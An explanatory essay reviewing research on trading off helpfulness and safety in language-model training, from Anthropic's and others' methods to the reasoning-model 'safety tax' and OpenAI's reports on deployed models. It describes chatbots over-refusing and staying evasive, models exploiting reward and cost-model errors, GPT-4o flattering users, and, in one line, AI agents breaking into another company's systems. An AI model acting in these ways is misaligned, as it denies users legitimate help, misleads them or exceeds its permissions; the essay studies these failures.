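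The first batch of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a surplus of harmlessness labels is unlikely to explain why training favored harmlessness. Nobody had declared harmlessness more important, either. Bai and colleagues attribute the result to harmlessness being easier to satisfy, because a chatbot only had to recognize a harmful request and decline it.

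The reference-model penalty was too weak to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence it multiplied was typically below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the chatbot's reward. When two responses differ by 0.1 points, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time.

The way the researchers collected the harmlessness data made the problem worse. Workers always continued with the more harmful response, so their conversations deteriorated and the data included few excellent replies to harmful requests. Such a reply might explain what is wrong with the request and try to talk the person out of it, which Bai and colleagues compare to hostage negotiation. The chatbot therefore learned what to avoid but had little incentive to do better than a flat refusal.

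They partly repaired the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which has much the same effect as increasing the weight on helpfulness. Suppose a chatbot cannot yet tell apart red-teaming prompts and ordinary requests when both mention distress. A canned reply about therapy gains 1 point on a red-teaming prompt and loses 2 on an ordinary request. With three red-teaming prompts for each ordinary request, the canned reply gains 3 points and loses 2, so training reinforces it. If the number of ordinary requests doubles, the reply loses 4 points instead, so training discourages it.

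Crowdworkers later rated the chatbots trained on both objectives as very helpful and much less harmful than chatbots trained only for helpfulness. The early failure was therefore neglect of helpfulness, which the developers could reduce without a new algorithm, and helpfulness never fell close to its minimum.

### Teaching a model to explain its refusals

Changing the mix of prompts did not remove the incentive to be evasive, because crowdworkers still preferred an evasive response to a harmful one. In *Constitutional AI*, an overlapping team at Anthropic (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) blamed this preference for chatbots that refused controversial questions and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. Their new method gave the chatbot better responses to learn from.

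In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. The researchers then tell it to criticize its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. In their example, someone asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the rewritten one explains that breaking in would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. A new model then learns from many such rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers, which gives reinforcement learning better responses to reinforce than bare refusals.

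In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers train a reward model on these AI judgments together with human judgments of helpfulness, and it scores the chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning.

*Constitutional AI* reports that its chatbots were "virtually never evasive." Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and the researchers converted these into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the new chatbots were less harmful than those trained on human feedback about harm.

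However, the test favored the new method. The researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, whereas the older chatbots had learned from workers who judged responses only by harm. Some of the measured improvement therefore reflects a new definition of a good answer, though that definition may well be closer to what people want.

The result depends on how harmlessness is measured. The researchers also trained a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful a red-teamer would consider an attempt to get harmful content. On this scale, the older chatbot trained for both objectives kept getting less harmful during training, but its harmlessness rating in the crowdworkers' comparisons fell late in training. The researchers attribute that fall to growing evasiveness.

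Too much training with the new method also made chatbots overly harsh or led them to add the same comforting phrases to most answers, such as telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for." The model could reuse these phrases, like refusals, for many prompts. The researchers got better behavior by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction. When the AI judge reasoned before choosing, it tended to be nearly certain and the chatbots became more extreme, so the researchers also limited its confidence in either response to between 40% and 60%.

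OpenAI made a related change in 2025, when it introduced what it calls safe completions with GPT-5. This approach focuses on the safety of the answer, whereas the earlier one trained a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. A model can then explain in general terms how a lock works without giving instructions for opening a particular one. This corresponds to rewarding the cautious answers in the earlier medication example.

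### A limit on harm with a moving weight

Both Anthropic projects used a single reward model to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separated the two objectives from the start. Crowdworkers first labeled each answer as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, so the worker never has to decide which matters more.

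Workers were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. When Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot on the overall preferences, helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate judgments. Collecting only overall preferences can therefore weaken an objective before a developer sets any weights.

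The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. A limit on harm needs a zero point, which a reward model's scores lack, so the researchers also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones. The chatbot had to maximize helpfulness while keeping its average cost below a limit, and the moving multiplier described earlier adjusted the weight on harm as needed.

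Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, and ran the process three times. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest chatbot with prompts and added the successful ones to the training data. Humans and GPT-4 then compared the final chatbot with the original. Each percentage is the share of comparisons the final chatbot would be expected to win, given its Elo gain.

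| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 364 points (89%) | 238 points (80%) |
| GPT-4 | 245 points (80%) | 268 points (82%) |

Human raters also found that the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In the third round, the chatbot was already safe enough, and training mostly kept harmlessness steady while helpfulness improved, as expected with a falling multiplier. All the conversations had a single turn, and many of the test prompts came from the 14 harm categories or from attacks, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

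To find out whether the moving multiplier was necessary, Dai and colleagues also trained chatbots with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but both chatbots still did worse in GPT-4's evaluations than the one trained with the moving multiplier.

This result needs explaining, because the optimal policy is the same for a multiplier that settles at 1.5 as for a fixed weight of 1.5. The researchers tested nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so they may have missed the best fixed weight. Changing the weight during training may also have helped the chatbot reach a policy that a fixed weight would have reached only slowly, if at all. Either way, adjusting the multiplier produced a good balance without a separate run for each candidate weight.

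### Harm that an average can hide

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead and added an adjustable margin to make the limit stricter.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, object that limiting only the average harmfulness lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones, which they call safety compensation. If the answers to two prompts have harmfulness scores of −10 and 5, where lower is safer, the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero. Lowering the limit to −3 would rule out this example, but the average would meet that limit too if the first answer were slightly safer.

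Their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and the average can reach zero only if every answer is safe. During training, a safe answer affects the chatbot only through its helpfulness, while an unsafe answer also incurs a penalty whose weight rises as violations accumulate.

The medication chatbot shows why this changes the outcome. Its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (10, 0) for full answers, (0, 10) for refusals and (4, 4) for cautious answers. If the minimum for harmlessness is 4, only full answers fall short, by 4 points. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per missing point, a full answer is worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and a cautious answer 4. A refusal is worth 0 because harmlessness above the minimum adds nothing. Cautious answers therefore have the highest value once $\lambda$ is greater than 1.5, although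 no weighted sum of the original scores could rank them first.

Peng and colleagues first tested the objection on a model whose average harm score was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Limiting average harm during training did not make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which both limit average harm. SACPO trains directly on human comparisons, first for one objective and then for the other.

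| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
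| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF supports the objection. Its average cost was well below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO cut this to 9% and scored higher on helpfulness, so the extra harm under Safe RLHF was not necessary for helpfulness.

RePO did not make every answer safe either. Peng and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a limit on every answer, but only if the penalty's weight can grow without bound, and in practice they capped it. A more serious problem is that they used the same cost model for training and for the first safety test, so the chatbot could have learned to exploit the cost model's errors. GPT-4, judging partly different prompts, rated 28% of the Alpaca model's answers unsafe after RePO. RePO nevertheless ranked first in both tests on both models, so its advantage is more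 credible than the exact percentages.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed a different weakness. A chatbot can meet a limit on the prompts used in training and miss it on new ones. Their method trains against a stricter limit and then tests the finished model on prompts held back for this purpose. It calculates an upper bound on the average cost,

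$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost on $m$ test prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ depends on the desired confidence. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns no model at all.

The guarantee still covers only the average cost. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers have a cost of −10 and half a cost of 5. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so with 1,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, $U$ is about −2.2. The chatbot passes a limit of zero even though half of its answers are harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts after release will be like the test prompts, which is unlikely if some users are looking for weaknesses.

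In 30 trials with a small model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that violated the limit. This is fairly good evidence that the method stays within the allowed rate, since a method that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row. But every model passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe models. In one trial at each of two stricter limits, −9 and −12, Safe RLHF failed and the new method succeeded.

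The stricter training also seems to have improved the chatbot itself. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, the new Llama model beat its Safe RLHF counterpart 55% to 30% on helpfulness and 46% to 29% on harmlessness, with the rest tied.

The third proposal, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. For the medication chatbot, any penalty greater than 1 per missing point selects the same mixture of full answers and refusals that best met the average limit earlier. The weight can no longer cycle, but 60% of the answers still score zero on harmlessness. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not apply to each answer and argue that a per-answer limit would make training brittle.

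Human raters preferred Pandit and colleagues' chatbot to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including on prompts designed to get around its safety training. The researchers had also built a new cost model, so this figure alone does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed. Of the three proposals, only RePO addresses safety compensation, and it has the best evidence of reducing the number of unsafe answers.

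### What the scores leave out

The new cost model was a response to errors in the Safe RLHF cost model. Pandit and colleagues gave the Safe RLHF model a question about how a character in a novel could pick a lock, with an answer that said to call a locksmith or wait. The model rated the answer unsafe. It also gave an unsafe rating to a refusal to help someone obtain government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical." A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid certain words, whether or not it became safer.

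Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to the rankings. When two answers are both harmless, a ranking still marks one as worse. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. They trained their own model only on labels, and it agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. It also did well on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. But they labeled any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the person's intent, so a realistic answer to the novelist would still count as harmful.

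Helpfulness scores have similar problems. Bai and colleagues wrote two answers to a question about American presidential elections, one admitting ignorance and one giving a polished explanation with false details, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). Their reward models gave the false explanation a much higher score. The crowdworkers whose choices trained these models agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred answers with broken links.

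Further training can widen the gap between a chatbot's reward score and its quality. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half and used only one of them to train a chatbot. The two reward models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the chatbot had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

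Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In Peng and colleagues' Alpaca results, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rated SACPO safer. Human raters found 2.45% of the final Safe RLHF chatbot's answers harmful, whereas GPT-4 rated 49% unsafe in Peng and colleagues' test of an Alpaca model trained by the same method. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too, so neither figure is a general rate of harm.

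All these tests rate text and don't measure what people do after reading it. If a model refused to answer a legitimate question about a medication and the person then took a dangerous dose, the refusal would still get full marks for harmlessness.

### Moving the frontier or choosing a point on it

Some of the reported improvements only reflect a different balance between helpfulness and safety. In Peng and colleagues' Llama results, SACPO gained 2.90 points of helpfulness and 54% of its answers were safe, while RePO gained only 0.16 points but 91% of its answers were safe.

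For the Alpaca model, however, RePO beat Safe RLHF on both objectives by every measure in the table. Chittepu and colleagues' model also beat its Safe RLHF counterpart on both. In each comparison, the researchers started from the same base model, so the Safe RLHF versions must have been short of the frontier of achievable trade-offs, at least as these judges measured it. The newer methods brought the models closer to that frontier.

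*Constitutional AI* more plausibly moved the frontier itself. A refusal with an explanation is about as harmless as one without, and it is more useful to the user. The new data encouraged the chatbot to explain its refusals, which the earlier data had barely done. Reweighting the earlier data could not have supplied the missing examples.

Other recent methods try to let users choose the balance between objectives after training. The simplest approach trains a separate model for every set of weights, which takes a lot of compute. Another uses less compute by training one specialist per objective and blending the specialists' parameters or outputs, but it does not train the blends themselves. *Which Preferences to Train On?* instead proposes MAESTRO, which trains a single model to follow weights written into the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. MAESTRO shifts training toward the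 weights at which the model currently earns the lowest weighted reward.

The researchers report that this gave the best range of trade-offs on most of their tasks and took 8.95 hours of GPU time, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights. But because MAESTRO maximizes ordinary weighted sums, even a perfect version could only match the best specialized model at each set of weights. It therefore makes the existing frontier easier to reach without extending it.

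The experiments also show that a model can lose the ability to adjust its balance between objectives. After training with mostly even weights, the model still offered a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the same training made the range collapse for humor and helpfulness. Training more often with weights that strongly favored one objective restored the range.

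## Experiments in which safety is missing from the reward

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the reward in a later stage may not cover behavior trained in an earlier one. For example, a company might train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and then train it on math problems, where refusals don't affect the reward and safety therefore has a weight of zero.

The refusals might persist, or they might decay because the same parameters produce both the refusals and the math. Training might also remove them if unsafe behavior helps the model earn the new reward. Only in that last case would the rewarded objective have displaced safety by competing with it. The theorem on omitted attributes assumes such competition, but refusing to plan a bank robbery does not lower a model's score on an algebra problem.

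### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Other groups had made all three by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions to hard problems. Before that training, Qwen-32B-instruct gave harmful answers to only about one in six harmful questions. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the reasoning training, then added their own safety training and measured the models again.

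Their safety stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses and there is no reward at all. They used 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, taken from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the same short piece of reasoning comes before every refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning instead. The results for the model called s1.1-32B were:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
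|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues write that reasoning training increased the harmful score by 43.7%, meaning percentage points. Harmful answers became about 3.6 times as common.

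Safety training after reasoning training reduced average reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 points with SafeChain, a loss the researchers call the safety tax. Training on DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight GPUs and left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training.

SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of another of the models, LIMO32B, by 8.1 points without making the model safer. Its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

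An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its standard may have been strict. The harmful question that Huang and colleagues use as an illustration asks for "the f word" in Spanish. But the judge and the prompts stayed the same throughout, so the rise from 16.7% to 60.4% is more informative than either figure alone. Other models have this problem too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, conclude from work up to June 2025 that advanced reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable on safety as other models.

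### Reinforcement learning on math and code

Both stages in the DirectRefusal and SafeChain experiments on s1.1-32B used imitation. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning does the same damage when a program checks the answers and the reward ignores safety. They examined six Qwen2.5 models trained this way, five on math and one on code, and two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, including s1.1-32B.

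The five safety tests contain 1,418 prompts, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and other harmful requests. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8 points.

The first average combines quite different cases. On BeaverTails, the largest of the five tests, the harmful answers changed as follows:

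| Starting model | Later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, math (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, math (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, math | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 14.3% | 17.1% |
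| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1-32B | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a model that had few guardrails to lose, so the Instruct models provide better evidence. Among those, the 32-billion-parameter model became somewhat less safe. Its score on one test rose by 5.8 points, well beyond sampling error, though its scores on the other four moved by 2.5 points at most. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the guardrails and did far less damage than imitation.

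Another weakness of the comparison is that a model that learns less may also forget less. Cho and colleagues say that reinforcement learning maintained or modestly improved reasoning in their models, whereas s1.1-32B had gained 22.6 points in Huang and colleagues' tests.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which assumes that a model first picks a path, roughly a line of reasoning, and then writes its answer. Each path has fixed probabilities of success and safety. Training multiplies the probability of picking each path by a factor that grows exponentially with the path's success rate, as in the earlier formula for the reference-model penalty. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, average safety stays the same.

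For example, suppose half of the paths succeed, and after training the model takes only those. If 80% of responses are safe on each kind of path, safety stays at 80%. If 60% are safe on the successful paths and 100% on the others, safety starts at 80% and falls to 60%.

When independence fails, Cho and colleagues can still bound the change in the safety rate by

$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

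where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The bound is often too loose to help. If a share $s$ of the paths succeed at first and all of them do after training, it equals $\sqrt{1/s - 1}$. That permits a change of 33 percentage points when $s$ is 90% and of 100 points when $s$ is 50%.

A more basic problem is that the argument treats each prompt separately. Math training computes rewards and penalties only on math prompts, while the safety tests use other prompts. The formula doesn't describe how a change made for one prompt affects others through shared parameters, which is how forgetting would happen, so the evidence that the model retains its safety behavior has to come from the experiments.

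### Why imitation forgets more

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, including two safety benchmarks. When the two methods produced similar gains on the trained task, supervised fine-tuning caused significantly larger losses on the other tasks, while reinforcement learning caused hardly any. Because the gains were similar, this result answers the objection that the reinforcement-learning models lost less only because they had learned less. However, the main measure averages losses over all the other tasks, so it doesn't isolate safety.

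They attribute the difference to who wrote the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly makes some of its existing behavior more common. Supervised fine-tuning can require it to imitate text it would almost never have written, including quirks of wording unrelated to the task.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, isolated this effect in a small network trained to identify handwritten digits as odd or even. The network answered by naming a digit, and any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. Reinforcement learning let the network keep giving whichever even digit it already favored, while supervised fine-tuning made it change its answers to match an arbitrary mix of labels. The more the network's behavior changed on this task, as measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot an older task, classifying pictures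 of clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method.

When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that required the least movement from the starting model, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore has an advantage because it tends to stay close to the starting model, and other methods can do the same. In language models, distance from the starting model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, but the researchers did not test whether those models still refused harmful requests.

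Reinforcement learning stayed close to the starting model in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, even though they didn't use a reference-model penalty. Chen and colleagues got similar results with a penalty weight of 0.05 and with no penalty, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues used weights of 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.001, a divergence of 10 lowers the reward by only 0.01, as much as one wrong answer in every hundred, which is too little to account for much of the retention.

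What the new task rewards may matter more than whether the model learns from its own attempts. A model can get algebra right without complying with harmful requests, but training on helpfulness alone might reward compliance. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-only reward model favored harmful answers, so a chatbot trained against it would get more reward by dropping its refusals, even if it learned from its own attempts. The findings on math and code shouldn't be extended to training on helpfulness alone.

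### Safety training in the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes much of the safety tax, training a model on safety examples in its own words should reduce the tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rephrase the reasoning and refusals in three safety datasets, then trained it on either the originals or the rewritten versions.

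| Safety examples | Reasoning accuracy | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal dataset removed about three quarters of the reasoning loss caused by training on it, but lowered safety by 3.2 points. Rewriting the STAR-1 dataset helped much less, so the wording of the data can't fully explain the loss.

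The results also depended on how heavily the researchers trained the model. When they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, at a lower learning rate, the rewritten DirectRefusal data raised safe answers to 98.7% and left reasoning at 59.2%, slightly above where it started. With the same light training, the original data did not change the rate of safe answers.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples raised safe answers from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. They infer that reasoning training had left the model's knowledge of safety in place and that a few examples could reactivate it. But the ten examples also made the model refuse harmless requests. Before safety training, it answered every harmless XSTest question that sounded dangerous, and afterward it answered 30% to 52% of them. A model that had learned to refuse anything suspicious would also do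 well on the harmful prompts, so the rise in safe answers shows that refusals are easy to bring back but is much weaker evidence that good judgment survived.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on text it had written itself. They told the model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then recorded its reasoning and response. They used a separate safety classifier to discard unsafe responses. They then trained the model on the remaining responses, with those instructions removed from the prompts, and on its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

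In Qwen3-4B, this cut harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 38.2% to 9.6% and raised average reasoning accuracy from 74.5% to 77.2%. Refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. Reasoning improved in four of the seven models tested and never fell by more than a point.

Safety improved less consistently. The smallest DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to 53% of the HarmBench prompts, down from 67%. Lee and colleagues used classifiers from the same family to filter the training data and to judge most of the safety tests, which may overstate the method's benefit. They acknowledge that the method assumes a model has already learned something about safety, so it might not work on one that never did.

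In the clearest test of whether the source of the text matters, Lee and colleagues trained each of two similarly sized models from different families on safety responses written by the other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy, compared with half a point when it learned from its own responses.

### Keeping reasoning without rewarding it

Other experiments do the reverse and reward safety but not reasoning. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B this way, using GRPO with rewards for safe content and correct format, and average reasoning accuracy went from 45.0% to 45.7%. *Beyond SFT* (2025) likewise reports little change on GPQA, with scores of 49.2% before safety training by reinforcement learning and 49.7% after. Supervised fine-tuning gave 47.5%, but on a 198-question test that is only about four fewer correct answers than reinforcement learning gave.

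A larger model did lose some general ability in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). GRPO with a single safety reward lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average score from 65.5% to 61.8%. Training a model on its own attempts therefore reduces forgetting but doesn't always prevent it.

Sun and colleagues' own method puts reasoning back into the reward and trains the model on both objectives together. When the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, it uses PCGrad to correct only the safety gradient, so a small enough safety update no longer undoes progress on reasoning.

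The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average general-ability score fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The general-ability average includes a larger drop on one coding benchmark, from 39.8% to 33.7%, so Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the method effectively eliminates the tax on general ability. The gradient correction doesn't account for most of the method's benefit, since removing it lowered the model's score by only 2.5 points on MATH500 and 1.2 points on the coding benchmark.

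Over-refusal was harder to avoid. The model's false refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3% even when the training mix included harmless prompts, and to 47.7% when it did not.

### Forgetting or collapse

Some of these losses are large enough to call a collapse. DirectRefusal reduced the MATH500 score of Xie and colleagues' model from 81.4% to 10.2%. But when the model learned the same refusals in its own words, it scored 65.6%. If safety had needed the capacity that math was using, rephrasing the refusals would not have preserved most of the math score. LIMO32B lost reasoning performance without becoming safer, which is also hard to explain as a trade-off between the two.

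One pattern does look like a trade. Among Huang and colleagues' three models, those that gained more from reasoning training also lost more safety:

| Model | Gain on GPQA | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 18.2 points | 43.7 points |
| DeepSeek32B | 15.2 points | 34.0 points |
| LIMO32B | 9.1 points | 12.8 points |

Forgetting would produce the same pattern, though, because a model that learns more has usually moved further from its starting point. Three models are too few to tell the two explanations apart, but the experiments with rewritten and swapped data favor forgetting.

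These results give little support to the idea that a strong reward drives out a competing objective. In most of them, the damage came from training the models to imitate examples, with no reward involved, and changing the examples or the method avoided much of it. The rise in false refusals more plausibly reflects a real conflict, because harmless and harmful requests can look alike, and a model that cannot tell them apart must get some of them wrong.

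## Reports from deployed systems

Companies rarely publish controlled experiments on the AI systems they sell, but they sometimes explain what went wrong with them. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of a model that flattered its users, a series of models that kept mentioning goblins, and a group of AI agents that broke into another company's systems.

### A reward for pleasing users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published its explanation a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

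OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one update. During reinforcement learning, it uses several rewards to score each response for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes involving the model's memory of users.

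OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new reward can have this effect even if the developer doesn't change the old one. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a bad business plan. The primary reward gives honest criticism 1 point and flattery 0.7, so training favors criticism. If the reward from the buttons has a weight of 1 and adds 0.5 points for flattery and nothing for criticism, flattery earns 1.2 points in total and criticism still earns 1. Flattery earns more at any weight above 0.6.

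OpenAI has established only part of its explanation. It knows that it added the reward and that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

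OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward. Withdrawing the update reversed every change at once, so the model's return to more balanced behavior doesn't show which change had made it less balanced.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as math, coding and chat, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

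That user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one measure in its trials, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of clicks. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, it would have looked better in the trial.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

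Of OpenAI's three accounts, this one most closely matches the claim that training collapses toward the most strongly rewarded objective. The model moved toward approval, and a behavior that OpenAI's own guidelines discourage became more common. But OpenAI calls a different reward primary, so approval probably didn't have the largest stated weight. Approval may have been easier to earn, or have varied more between responses. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check either explanation.

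It also gives no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so the size of the increase is unknown. The good evaluation results suggest that many other abilities did not get worse. Because OpenAI withdrew the model within days, nobody can say whether further training would have corrected the problem.

### A habit that spread from one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odder case with better evidence about its cause. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

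OpenAI found that "Nerdy," a playful personality that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblins therefore came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

A reward that encouraged the Nerdy style in training also unintentionally favored mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks and found that this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

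The model received the reward only when it had instructions to be Nerdy. But as creature words became more common in those responses, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. For example, if the rate doubled from 4% to 8% with the instructions, it might also have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% without them.

Developers reuse some of a model's responses in later supervised fine-tuning, so the habit could also spread through training data without the reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

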